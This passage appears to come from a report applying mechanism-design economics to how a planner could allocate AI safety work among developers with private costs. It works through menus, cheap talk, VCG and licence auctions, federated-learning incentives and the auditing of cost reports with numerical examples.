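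Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study a similar problem, in which a regulator gives a monopolist a list of permitted outputs. They rule out payments partly because regulators often have no authority to levy taxes or pay subsidies. Under fairly general conditions, the best policy is a price cap, which amounts to a minimum output. Firms with low enough costs choose freely above the minimum, firms with higher costs produce exactly the minimum, and those with the highest costs may shut down. Unlike the menu of 3 or 9, this list has no gap in the middle.

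If a regulator may charge firms but not pay them, it has another way to tell low-cost firms from high-cost ones. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, find conditions under which it should leave prices below a benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates. This rewards a low-cost firm for charging less by letting it set its own price. Sometimes the best policy is not to regulate the firm at all, which is more likely when customers don't respond much to price, high costs are common, or the regulator cares less about redistributing profit to consumers.

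In the running example, the planner could achieve the full-information optimum by charging a fee. It would offer 12 units with no fee or 4 units with a fee of 16. The low-cost developer would be indifferent between the two and could take the 12, while the high-cost developer would take the 4. But the high-cost developer would lose 16 overall, so it might withdraw from the market. Wei and Zou's regulator faces the same problem because taxing high prices can drive out high-cost firms.

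A planner can also let one developer's options depend on another's report. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) analyses such menus for a planner that cares about coordination between two parties. In the weakest-link version of the running example, the planner could require 6 units from both developers if either reports low costs, and 4 from both if neither does. A developer's own report changes nothing if its rival reports low costs. If its rival reports high costs, a low-cost developer prefers 6 units and a high-cost developer prefers 4, so each tells the truth. The average net benefit is 37.5 per developer, compared with 36 if the planner requires 6 units from everyone and 42 with full information.

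### Why a planner that can commit should never do worse

A planner can reproduce independent choice by putting every possible amount of safety on its menu, because each developer then picks the amount it would have chosen anyway. The planner would offer a different menu only if it expected a better result, so central allocation should never do worse than independent choice. When β is ½, it does better by 9.

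This is a simple case of a revelation-principle argument. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains that a central office can replicate any division of authority by collecting everyone's information and issuing instructions that lead to the same decisions. Nobody has a reason to lie to the office, because it has promised to use the information as its owners would have.

The argument is correct, but it compares independent choice with the best a planner could do in principle. Whether an actual planner does as well depends on several assumptions.

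The menu works only if the planner keeps its promise not to change the requirements after developers choose. Once a developer chooses 9 units, the planner knows that the developer's costs are low and would like to raise the requirement to 12. The developer would not agree to this, but the planner might impose it anyway. A developer that expects 9 to become 12 will choose the smaller option, and its choice will no longer reveal that its costs are low.

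Governments sometimes try to solve this problem by handing decisions to an independent body, such as a central bank. Mookherjee points out that it's unclear why a government would find it easier to commit to delegating a decision than to commit to the decision itself. The same doubt applies to independent choice. A planner that can't be trusted to honour a menu may not be trusted to leave developers alone either, and a developer that expects its spending to determine next year's requirement has a reason to spend less now.

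The planner also needs to want what is good for society. If it valued each unit of safety at 24 instead of 12, perhaps because it would take the blame for an accident but not for wasted money, it would require 12 units from everyone. The average net benefit would be zero, compared with 36 under independent choice. The replication argument would still hold, but it would only show that the planner had served its own aims as well as it could.

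To design a good menu, the planner also needs some knowledge of the likely costs. The menu of 3 or 9 units is designed for a θ of either 1 or 3. If the supposedly low-cost developer actually has a θ of 1.1, its gain from 9 units falls to about 9.5, while its gain from 3 units is still about 13, so it chooses 3. The planner can leave a margin for error by offering 2.5 or 7.5 units instead. A developer would then choose 7.5 units as long as its θ was no higher than 1.2, but the average net benefit would fall from 45 to 41.25 if the original costs were right.

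A larger mistake can make central allocation worse than independent choice. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. Almost every developer then takes 3 units from the menu, and the average net benefit is 27, compared with 29.7 under independent choice. Requiring 6 units from everyone still yields 36, because the average cost hasn't changed. A planner that knows little beyond the average cost should probably set a uniform requirement rather than offer the menu.

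Finally, developers have to be able to tell the planner what it needs to know. Mookherjee notes that experts may not share a vocabulary with the planner, and that the planner may have limited time to process their reports and may have to decide before everyone has finished explaining. A developer with a long technical account of why a safeguard slows its models might have to reduce it to a few numbers on a form.

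When messages are limited in this way, leaving decisions to those with the information can be strictly better. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein get a related result in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* by limiting how many contingencies a contract can cover. Delegation is more flexible, but whoever receives authority may misuse it. According to Mookherjee, delegation is better if the planner can monitor what happens closely enough, and may be worse otherwise.

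The planner can gain this flexibility without giving up all its authority. Mookherjee reports later work with Masatoshi Tsumagari in which the planner writes everyone's contracts but leaves production decisions to the people who do the work. This generally outperforms central control of production as long as the planner can check the messages those people exchange. A safety planner could similarly set rewards or limits and let developers choose their own amounts within them. This would be closer to setting a price or a minimum than to writing a detailed plan.

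Developers might also collude on their reports. That would make a planner's job harder, but Mookherjee doesn't find it a convincing reason to prefer delegation, because those who receive authority can collude too.

### When the planner can't commit

Without commitment, a report is what economists call *cheap talk*. The sender can't prove the claim and loses nothing by making it, and the receiver can't promise in advance how it will respond. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a plain-language account of the research paper of the same name, explains that such messages may be vague and leave the receiver with less information than it needs.

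In the running example, cheap talk conveys no information if β is below ⅔. A developer that convinced the planner that its costs were low would have to produce 12 units. If it claimed high costs instead, even a suspicious planner would ask for no more than 6, which the developer would prefer. The planner therefore ignores the reports and returns to the uniform rule.

| Captured share β | Independent choice | Planner that can't commit | Best menu with commitment |
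|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 21 | 36 | 36 |
| ½ | 36 | 36 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 40.3 | 36 | 47.5 |
| ¾ | 45 | 48 | 48 |

Independent choice does better than a planner that can't commit when β is between ½ and ⅔. Above ⅔, the planner's advantage returns because a low-cost developer then prefers 12 units to 4. That result should be treated with caution because, if costs could take many values, developers would again have reason to exaggerate slightly and the planner would not get exact reports.

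Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study cheap talk with many possible reports. In their model, a company has two divisions, each with its own local conditions, a₁ and a₂, which only its manager observes. The company makes one decision for each division, d₁ and d₂. The first division loses

(d₁ − a₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

and the second division's loss has the same form. Each division wants a decision that suits its local conditions, but both lose when their decisions differ. The number δ measures how much coordination matters. Two AI developers choosing a format for safety tests would face a similar trade-off, since each would like tests designed for its own systems but both would benefit from comparable results.

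Each manager gives a weight of λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, so they care about both equally when λ is ½ and only about their own when λ is 1. Under centralisation, the managers report to a headquarters that makes both decisions to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, they talk to each other and then make their own decisions.

Managers exaggerate in both cases. Headquarters moves the two decisions closer together than either manager would like, so a manager with unusual local conditions claims that they are even more unusual. When managers talk to each other, each wants the other to make a larger adjustment, which again rewards exaggeration. Let b be the fraction by which a manager would like the listener to overestimate how unusual conditions are. Alonso and colleagues find that

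b = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ)

when the listener is headquarters, and

b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ)

when the listener is the other manager. As δ rises, the first expression increases and the second decreases. Headquarters pays less attention to local conditions when coordination matters more, so managers exaggerate more to make themselves heard. But a manager who has to coordinate with a colleague becomes more responsive to what the colleague says, which reduces the colleague's need to exaggerate.

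The listener knows all this and discounts the reports. Managers can then credibly reveal only the range in which their conditions lie. The ranges are narrow near the average and widen towards the extremes, so talk is least informative when conditions are most unusual. The fraction of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) that remains is b/(3 + 4b). With λ at ¾, the formulas give these results:

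| Who receives the report | δ = 1 | δ = 4 | δ very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 6.9% | 9.0% | 10% |
| The other manager | 12.4% | 10.8% | 10% |

Managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other. Decentralisation can still perform better because each manager knows their own conditions and can respond to them without a report.

Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralisation does better than centralisation whenever λ is above ½ but below 17/28 (about 0.61), however much coordination matters, and for any λ if coordination matters little enough. Centralisation does better only when coordination is important and managers are strongly biased towards their own divisions. This qualifies the usual view that a greater need for coordination calls for a central authority.

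The differences can be small, though. With δ and the total variance of local conditions both set to 1, even a fully informed headquarters would lose 0.40. If λ is 0.6, the formulas give a loss of about 0.420 under decentralisation and 0.421 under centralisation. If λ is 1, the losses are 0.50 and 0.46 respectively.

### Why rival companies are not like divisions

A company's owners can reduce managers' bias. Alonso and colleagues describe how General Motors once gave division managers a share of their own divisions' profits, which encouraged some to act against the interests of the whole company. General Motors later linked their bonuses to company-wide profits too, and set up committees where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. These cases are informal evidence, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no econometric study that had tested the model's predictions.

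Independent AI developers have no common owner to adjust their incentives in this way. A developer that cares only about its own profit has a λ of 1, and one that gains when its rival fails is more biased than any manager in the model. At a λ of 1, decentralisation outperforms centralisation only if δ is below about 0.2. The strongest result in favour of decentralisation, that it is better however much coordination matters, therefore doesn't apply to these developers.

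Timing may also favour a planner. If one division decides first, it can follow its own preferences and leave the other to adjust. Alonso and colleagues find that centralisation then outperforms decentralisation for any λ above ½, once coordination is important enough. The frontier AI companies are often in this position, because one releases a model or publishes a testing method before the others have chosen theirs.

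AI developers deciding how much safety to produce differ from the model's divisions in a more basic way. If δ is zero in the model, neither division's decision affects the other, and both managers choose what is best for the company. But an AI developer can impose risks on people outside the company even if it has no need to coordinate with its rivals. So the case for leaving divisions alone when coordination matters little doesn't show that developers will spend enough on safety.

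The model is more useful for decisions about common standards. A regulator that insists on one set of safety tests for every developer should expect each of them to exaggerate how unusual its systems are. The more firmly it insists, the less it can learn from what they say. But the regulator can't assume that developers would be more honest with each other, and unlike the headquarters in the model, it may lack the authority to make the final decision.

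## Paying developers for truthful cost reports

Suppose two developers need the same test for a dangerous capability, and either could build it for both. The work would cost one developer 4 and the other 7, and each knows only its own cost. The planner asks for bids, gives the task to the lower bidder and pays it the other developer's bid. If both bid their real costs, the lower bidder receives 7, spends 4 and keeps 3.

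Neither developer can do better by lying, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it wins. If the cheaper developer bid 6, it would still win and still receive 7. If it bid 8, it would lose the task and the profit. If its rival had bid 3 and it undercut that bid, it would receive 3 for work that costs it 4.

The 3 that the cheaper developer keeps is its information rent, since a planner that knew both costs would have paid only 4. If the planner tried to save this money by paying the winner its own bid, bidders would overbid to secure a profit, as Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. The cheaper developer would try to bid just under its rival, and if it bid too high, the task would go to the developer whose cost is 7. That would waste resources, whereas the rent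 only moves money from the planner to a developer.

Two bidders can easily rig such an auction. If the developer with the higher cost agrees to bid 20, the winner receives 20 and the two can split the proceeds. If only one developer can do the task, there is no rival bid to set the price.

### Paying for truth in the running example

A planner that wants more safety from some developers than from others can offer a menu of safety levels, each with its own payment. In the running example with a captured share β of ½, without the planner's intervention, the low-cost developer produces 6 units and gains 18, while the high-cost developer produces 2 and gains 6. The planner offers developers a choice between producing 12 units for a payment of 22 and producing 4 units for a payment of 6.

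The low-cost developer gains 22 from either option, so slightly raising the payment for 12 units will persuade it to choose that option. The high-cost developer gains 6 from the smaller option, the same as it would gain acting alone, and would lose heavily from the larger one. The planner achieves the full-information optimum, and no developer is worse off than under independent choice.

If the planner knew the costs, payments of 18 and 6 would be enough. The low-cost developer's information rent is therefore 4, or 2 per developer on average. The last column below assumes, as before, that raising money costs society an extra 25 percent.

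| Scheme | Average payment | Average net benefit | After the cost of raising money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subsidy of 6 per unit | 48 | 48 | 36 |
| Paid menu | 14 | 48 | 44.5 |
| Payments if the planner knew the costs | 12 | 48 | 45 |
| Unpaid menu of 3 or 9 units | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The flat subsidy is expensive mainly because it pays for every unit, including those the developers would have produced anyway. The unpaid menu from the previous section does slightly better than the paid one once the cost of raising money is counted, but it leaves both developers worse off than if the planner had left them alone. A government could impose the unpaid menu, but a voluntary consortium could not. In this example, most of the money goes toward getting the developers to agree, and only a little toward getting them to report their costs truthfully.

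The planner can eliminate the rent by asking the high-cost developer for about 3.5 units instead of 4 and paying it less. A low-cost developer is then less tempted to report high costs, and the average after subtracting the cost of raising money rises to 45.1.

A paid menu has the same practical requirements as an unpaid one, and developers may still struggle to quantify their own costs, a difficulty that Landolt and colleagues try to get around. They start from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973, which is the general form of the opening auction. It pays each participant the amount by which its presence lowers everyone else's costs. In the opening example, the higher-cost developer would spend 7 without the lower-cost one and spends nothing with it, so the mechanism pays the lower-cost developer 7.

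Landolt and colleagues estimate each participant's costs by asking it to choose between pairs of possible assignments, rather than asking for the costs directly. An engineer who can't put a price on a month of retraining may well know whether it would be worse than giving up some chips. They prove that the most a participant can gain by answering dishonestly is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many. However, the method assumes that costs are a weighted sum of features the planner already knows about, and the case study concerns household electricity use, where the choices are simpler than those AI developers face.

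### A standard that binds both developers

A joint safety standard imposes costs on every developer, unlike the test, which only one developer had to build. Suppose a standard is worth 8 to each of two developers. Complying costs each of them either 5 or 9, and only that developer knows which. The planner should adopt the standard if the total cost is below the total value of 16, which holds unless both costs are 9.

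With one developer of each type, adopting the standard brings 16 in benefits for 14 in costs, a total gain of 2. The low-cost developer gains 3 and the high-cost one loses 1. The VCG mechanism charges each developer for the harm its report does to the other. If the planner considered only the high-cost developer, it would reject the standard. The low-cost developer's report reverses that decision and costs the other developer 1, so the low-cost developer pays 1. The high-cost developer's report doesn't change the decision, so it pays nothing. After the payment, the low-cost developer gains 2, the high-cost developer still loses 1, and the planner has a surplus of 1.

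Giving the surplus to the high-cost developer would reward lying. Suppose both developers actually have low costs. If they say so, each gains 3 and nobody pays anything. If one of them claims 9 instead, the planner still adopts the standard, and the liar also collects the compensation, for a gain of 4. The other developer has the same incentive to lie. If both claim 9, the reported costs come to 18 and the planner rejects a standard that would have produced a total gain of 6.

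A low-cost developer that lies also takes a risk, because the standard fails if its rival really does have high costs. If p is the chance that the rival has low costs and admits it, a low-cost developer expects 2 + p from honesty and 4p from claiming a cost of 9. Lying is the better choice only if p is above ⅔. If high and low costs are equally likely, the low-cost developer can pay 1 to the high-cost one. Each developer then does best to be honest if the other is, neither loses, and no money is left over. If p is above ⅔, no payments between the two developers can achieve all three.

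The planner could also avoid the surplus here by adopting the standard whenever either developer reports 5 and making no payments. Neither developer would gain by lying, but the high-cost developer would still lose 1. The difficulty is compensating that developer, which becomes much harder when costs can take more than two values.

### What the theorems rule out

According to *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2006), Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no rule can both make honesty each participant's best choice, whatever the others do, and always produce an efficient outcome. Efficiency here requires that the participants leave no money unused. The result depends on every participant having private information. If one participant's preferences are known, as a regulator's might be, that participant can absorb a surplus or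 cover a deficit. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle for a consortium of developers with no outside party than for a government.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found that the payments can sum to zero if honesty only has to be each participant's best choice on average, when the others are honest too. The others pay each participant the expected benefit that its report brings them. In the example at even odds, reporting 5 guarantees adoption, which is worth 1 on average to the other developer. Reporting 9 leads to adoption only if the other developer has low costs, which is worth 1.5 on average to that developer. When the reports differ, the low-cost developer therefore pays the other the difference of 0.5. Even with this payment, a high-cost developer expects to lose 0.25, so it would rather stay out.

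*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that this participation problem has no general solution. It considers one buyer and one seller of an indivisible object. Each knows only its own valuation, and the two valuations are independent. The ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Under these conditions, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can at once ensure trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, give both parties reason to be honest, and leave neither expecting to lose.

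Suppose one developer could fix a flaw in software that another developer relies on. The cost of the fix and its value to the other developer are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The fix is worth making half the time, and the average gain, counting the cases with no fix, is ⅙. The subsidy needed to get every worthwhile fix made is also ⅙, so it would use up the entire gain.

Without a subsidy, the two developers do best by making a deal only when the fix's value exceeds its cost by at least ¼. This captures 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 percent, so the loss that the theorem makes unavoidable is moderate in this case. The developers can achieve this with a simple procedure in which each side names a price and, if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint.

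Myerson and Satterthwaite also explain why their theorem need not apply to the example with costs of 5 or 9. If the seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 works perfectly. Once intermediate valuations are possible, even with a small probability, no mechanism works perfectly. A numerical example with two types can therefore make voluntary agreement look easier than it is.

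Another assumption is that how much money an object is worth to a party doesn't depend on how much money that party has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relax this assumption and find that efficient trade is sometimes possible. Relaxing it probably matters less for large companies whose payments are small compared with their budgets.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results in which trade in ordinary markets becomes almost perfectly efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But a standard that binds everyone becomes harder to agree on as the group grows. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that voluntary agreement on a public good can become almost impossible in a large group, even when the good is almost certainly worth having. Their result applies when the cost grows with the size of the group, any member can refuse, and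 some members may value the good at less than their share of its cost.

An example with a thousand developers, half of whom have compliance costs of 9, shows why. The standard would produce an average gain of 1 per developer, but each high-cost developer would need a payment of 1 to agree to it. One report among a thousand almost never changes the decision, so a low-cost developer can claim a cost of 9 and collect the payment at almost no risk. To keep reports truthful, the scheme would have to pay all thousand developers, which leaves nobody to fund the payments.

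The arrangement that worked for two developers at even odds doesn't work for five, which is roughly the number at the frontier. Suppose each is equally likely to have low or high costs, and the standard is worthwhile if at least two have low costs. The average total gain is about 5.3. But a low-cost developer that claims a cost of 9 will still see the standard adopted 69 percent of the time, and each time it will be 4 better off than a developer whose costs really are high. Removing the temptation to overstate costs requires leaving the low-cost developers about 6.9 in total on average, which is 1.6 more than the standard produces.

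An outside funder could supply the missing 1.6. A government could also require developers to take part, and the mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet would then be enough. Montero mentions designs by Varian and by John Duggan and Joanne Roberts that balance the budget if the firms know each other's costs but the regulator doesn't. Rival developers may know more about each other than a regulator does, but probably not enough for these designs. The theorems are therefore a much bigger obstacle for voluntary consortia than for planners with public money or legal authority.

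### Kwerel's licences and Montero's auction

Pollution regulators also don't know firms' costs, and economists have designed more practical schemes for them. In 1977 Evan Kwerel proposed that a regulator issue transferable licences to pollute and promise to buy back any that firms don't use. Firms would report what licences are worth to them, which depends on what it would cost them to pollute less, and the regulator would use these reports to set both the number of licences and the buyback price.

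Suppose firms together value the next licence at 12 − x when they already hold x, and the next unit of pollution causes x in harm. The regulator should issue 6 licences, which will sell for 6 each. If the firms exaggerate their valuation by 4, the regulator issues 8 licences and offers to buy them back at 8, so the market price rises to 8. If they understate it by 4, the regulator issues only 4 licences, and scarcity raises the price to 8. Either lie makes licences more expensive, so firms that must buy all their licences do best by telling the truth.

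Dasgupta and colleagues identify several limits to this scheme. It needs a competitive market for licences, and hence many firms. It becomes cumbersome or unworkable if a unit of pollution from one firm does more harm than a unit from another. A firm does best by reporting honestly only if the other firms are honest, and the payments don't balance. Frontier AI has few developers, and their systems may pose very different risks, so the first two limits would probably apply.

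The scheme does worse if the regulator gives the licences away. In the example, honest firms receive 6 licences and spend 18 on cleaning up. If they exaggerate by 4, they spend 32 on cleaning up but earn 32 by selling licences back, so regulation costs them nothing. If they exaggerate by 8, they make a profit of 30. Montero proves that firms then exaggerate as much as the rules allow, even without an agreement to do so.

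Auctioning the licences at a single price may not solve the problem either, because bidders have a reason to understate their demand to keep the price low. A firm that expects cheap licences can then exaggerate its costs in its report to the regulator, buy a large number of licences and sell them back at a profit.

Montero's own auction, published in 2008, removes these incentives with refunds. Each firm states how many licences it would buy at each price. The regulator combines these bids with its own estimate of the harm, sells the licences at the resulting price and refunds part of the revenue. It sets each refund so that the firm pays exactly for the harm it causes to the public and to the other bidders. Each firm then does best by bidding honestly, whatever the other firms do.

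If the example has one firm, it buys 6 licences at a price of 6 and gets half its money back, so it pays 18, which equals the harm from its pollution. If two identical firms make up the same total demand, each spends 18 on 3 licences and gets a refund of 3, so together they pay 30. The share of the money refunded shrinks as the number of firms grows, and with ten identical firms it is 2.6 percent.

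The two firms could gain by colluding in the auction. They could let one of them bid for both, pay 18 instead of 30 and share the saving of 12. But they would still buy 6 licences and want to divide them in the cheapest way. Montero proves that the most profitable agreement always leaves the allocation efficient, so a cartel costs the government revenue without increasing pollution. Less profitable agreements, such as understating demand together, would be inefficient, but Montero sees no reason for a cartel that can enforce the most profitable agreement to choose another. By contrast, a cartel would distort the allocation under the tax scheme that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed as an alternative to Kwerel's.

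The regulator can't return all the revenue without weakening the incentives, but it can come close. Montero suggests basing each firm's extra refund on what the others would have paid if that firm had not taken part. With ten identical firms and straight-line cost and harm curves, these refunds total 90 to 111 percent of the revenue. With three firms the range is 60 to 150 percent, so a planner with only a few developers could face a large deficit.

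The closest equivalent for AI would be a licence to impose risk. Montero assumes that the regulator can accurately measure each firm's pollution, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk that way. The auction also works for a fixed supply, so a planner could use it to divide a stock of compute. However, honest bids would show only how much each developer values the compute. If a developer that receives compute for safety can move its other chips to commercial work, the highest bidder may be the one with the best commercial use for those chips rather than the one that can produce the most safety.

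### An auction for safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction for AI companies. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance with a requirement such as safety or fairness. Each developer spends money to make its model more compliant, then submits it. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and approves the rest. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an *all-pay auction* because developers who lose can't recover what they spent.

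Each developer privately knows how much it values deployment and the premium. Suppose reaching the minimum costs 0.5, deployment is worth 0.6 to a developer, and the premium is worth 0.2. With only a minimum standard, the developer would spend 0.5 and gain 0.1. For one distribution of values that Bornstein and colleagues consider, their formulas imply that it would spend about 0.56 in the auction, win the premium 55 percent of the time, and gain about 0.16 on average. A developer that valued deployment at only 0.46 would stay out under the minimum standard but enter the auction.

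Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent. Both are the largest gains their formulas give for assumed distributions of values, and no companies took part. Compliance here is measured by spending, which may not raise safety by the same percentage. Part of the improvement presumably comes from the premium itself, because the minimum standard used for comparison offers no reward beyond deployment. Since developers can't deploy a model without submitting it, higher participation also means more models reach the market.

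The auction depends on the regulator being able to measure compliance. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which averages expert assessments of AI companies, as evidence that this is possible. Such scores may distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but an auction has to rank models that may score similarly, with money at stake. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of a reliable evaluation to future work and suggest giving the regulator access to the models, backed by audits and legal penalties.

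More importantly for the allocation problem, every developer in the model pays the same price for a given level of compliance, so they all have the same θ in terms of the running example. The only cost data come from an image classifier, where raising the share of minority faces in the training data from 5 to 50 percent cut a measure of unfairness from 22.55 to 9.38. This supports the assumption that better compliance costs more, but it doesn't show that every company pays the same price. In the auction, the developers that value the premium most do the most safety work, even if others could do it at lower cost.

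### Making non-compliance unprofitable

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to regulate developers that know more than the regulator about how their models behave. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers a menu of licences, each of which sets how much the developer may earn based on test results. The aim is that a developer with a non-compliant model can expect no more than its fee back from any licence, while at least one licence is profitable for a developer with a compliant model.

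Suppose the fee is 15, and a licence lets a developer earn 250 if its model passes a test and nothing otherwise. To deter developers of non-compliant models, the test must pass such models at most 6 percent of the time, since 6 percent of 250 is 15. A developer whose compliant model has a 50 percent chance of passing would expect to earn 125 before the fee. The regulator doesn't need to ask developers whether their models comply, because those who know their models don't comply won't apply.

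Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. Many sensible rules fail the first requirement. For example, a rule might require a model to be more than 70 percent accurate for each of two groups of users. One model is 95 percent accurate for the first group and 55 percent for the second, and another has the reverse pattern. Both fail, but a developer that picks between them at random for each query achieves 75 percent accuracy for both groups. The regulator can't distinguish this mixture from a single model that is 75 percent accurate for both groups, so it must either accept both or reject both.

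Checklists tend to have the same weakness. If a model must pass several tests, a mixture of models that fail different tests may pass them all. This matters for AI safety because regulators would usually want to check for several dangers at once. A stricter rule can ban all such mixtures, but it will also keep out some compliant developers.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model trained not to rely on the background earned a licence worth the full 250. An ordinary model, which often relied on the background, never earned back the fee. The experiment shows that the method can work when the regulator knows what kind of mistake to look for.

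The scheme doesn't use safety costs. A compliant developer will enter if it expects to earn more than the fee, but the model leaves out what the developer spent to become compliant. The model also covers only one developer at a time, so the scheme can keep out unsafe AI systems but can't determine which developer should do more safety work.

### Paying for contributions to a shared model

Research on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their raw data, comes closer to the problem of dividing work. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) consider participants that each want the model to be accurate on their own kind of data. Each participant pays for the examples it contributes, but all of them benefit from the trained model.

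Suppose Alice mostly sees one kind of case and Bob mostly sees another, and each needs the model to handle both. One example from each of them will usually be enough. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to keep collecting until she finds a case of Bob's kind. If such cases make up 1 percent of her data, that takes about 100 examples on average. Neither can improve on this situation alone, so it can persist even though cooperation would take far fewer examples.

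A planner could assign each participant a number of examples to contribute. Finding the cheapest assignment is computationally hard even if the planner knows everyone's data, but Procaccia and colleagues give a practical method that comes reasonably close. Because the data are private, a participant might misdescribe its own to get a smaller assignment. To prevent this, the planner pays each participant the cost of its assigned contribution, plus or minus a fixed amount. A larger assignment then leaves the participant no worse off, and telling the truth ensures that the model meets its needs.

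This rule works because the planner knows what each example costs every participant. Procaccia and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, since contracts may fix the price of labelling in advance. A frontier developer's safety work has no such fixed prices. If the planner had to rely on reported costs, a participant whose examples cost 4 could report 7 and keep the difference. The auction at the start of this section was meant to solve this problem.

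The rule also requires outside money or fees from participants. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with two participants and approximate assignments, it is essentially the only rule that gives participants no reason to misreport and whose payments depend on a participant's report only through the resulting contributions. A more elaborate formula of this kind therefore wouldn't save money.

Other work on federated learning makes different trade-offs. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) builds on a mechanism whose payments always sum to zero and whose equilibria maximise a measure of welfare if everyone contributes. Participants choose visible contributions, so the planner doesn't need them to report hidden costs. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) does deal with hidden valuations. It describes an auction for access to private data in which sellers should bid honestly,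 nobody should lose by taking part, and total payments must stay within a fixed budget. It doesn't list buying from the lowest-cost sellers as a requirement.

Participation also depends on what a developer could do alone. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) assumes that any participant can leave and train on its own data, so a mechanism has to offer each participant at least what it would get by leaving. For AI developers, the equivalent of leaving is choosing their safety spending independently. A developer that captures much of the benefit of its own safety work needs a smaller payment to join a scheme that asks it to do more, because the extra work is worth more to it. In the running example, a low-cost developer needs a payment of 18 to move to 12 units when β is ½, but only 4.5 when β is ¾.

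A developer can report its costs honestly and still not do the work it is paid for. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) warns that a badly designed data market can lead sellers to fabricate data and collect payment without spending anything to gather it. A developer paid for 12 units of safety has the same incentive if the planner can't tell 12 units from 4. In the running example with β at ½, a high-cost developer that took the payment of 22 but produced only 2 units would gain 28 instead of 6.

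## Auditing cost reports and keeping them from rivals

A planner that can't pay for honest reports can check them and punish the false ones. The threat works if the penalty that a liar expects is larger than what the lie brings in:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying.

When a planner believes every report and the captured share β is ½, a low-cost developer gets 0 by telling the truth and 16 by claiming high costs. Suppose the planner audits one in four of the developers that report high costs, and an audit exposes a false report 80 percent of the time. A false report then has a 20 percent chance of being detected, so the penalty must exceed 80 to deter lying. If the planner also requires developers caught lying to produce the full 12 units, they lose the gain of 16 too, and any penalty above 64 is enough. Both penalties are large compared with the 18 that the low-cost developer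 would gain from its safety work if the planner did not intervene.

Honest reports raise the average net benefit to the full 48, but the unpaid menu of 3 or 9 units already yields 45 without audits. Auditing is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 3 per developer. Half of the developers have high costs and the planner audits a quarter of those, or one in eight developers overall, so each audit must cost less than 24.

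The planner can use a smaller penalty if it asks for slightly less. If it offers 4 or 10 units instead of 4 or 12, the gain from lying falls from 16 to 6. A penalty of just over 30 is then enough, instead of 80, and the average net benefit is still 47.

Auditors sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers with high costs. If they do so a quarter as often as they catch liars, an average penalty of 16 for liars means an average penalty of 4 for honest high-cost developers. These developers only break even on their assigned safety work before penalties, so they would lose 4 on average. Reducing that loss requires more accurate audits, because making audits rarer and penalties heavier leaves it unchanged.

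Small lies are also a problem if developers can report any number. A low-cost developer that reports a θ of 1.2 instead of 1 is assigned 10 units and gains 10, more than half the 18 it could gain from its best lie. An audit that is accurate only to within 20 percent would miss this lie.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can read compute logs to see which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Payroll records show who worked on a safety team, and test records show which tests the developer ran and when. These records are all evidence about spending, but an auditor will find it harder to establish whether the spending was necessary, or whether it went to safety at all.

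In the running example, a low-cost developer that poses as a high-cost one spends 8 to produce 4 units of safety, while a real high-cost developer would spend 24. To pass an audit of its accounts, the low-cost developer has to show another 16 of spending. If it spends that money on useless work, it loses exactly what it gained by lying, so it has nothing to gain from the lie. But if it can relabel 16 of capability research that it was going to do anyway, the lie costs it nothing. An audit of spending is therefore only as good as the auditor's ability to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because much research is both.

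A labelling rule like Anthropic's, which counts compute as capability when it serves safety and capability equally, helps auditors a little. They could confirm that the company applied the rule to every job, but not that the rule classifies jobs correctly.

Auditors need engineering judgement to decide whether the work was needed. They can use the logs to confirm that a safeguard took a month of retraining, but not to tell whether a better team could have done it in a week. An auditor could compare the figure with what other developers spent on similar safeguards, but the planner asked for reports because it expected developers' costs to differ, so a higher figure wouldn't by itself show that the work was unnecessary.

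### The auditors that companies have promised to hire

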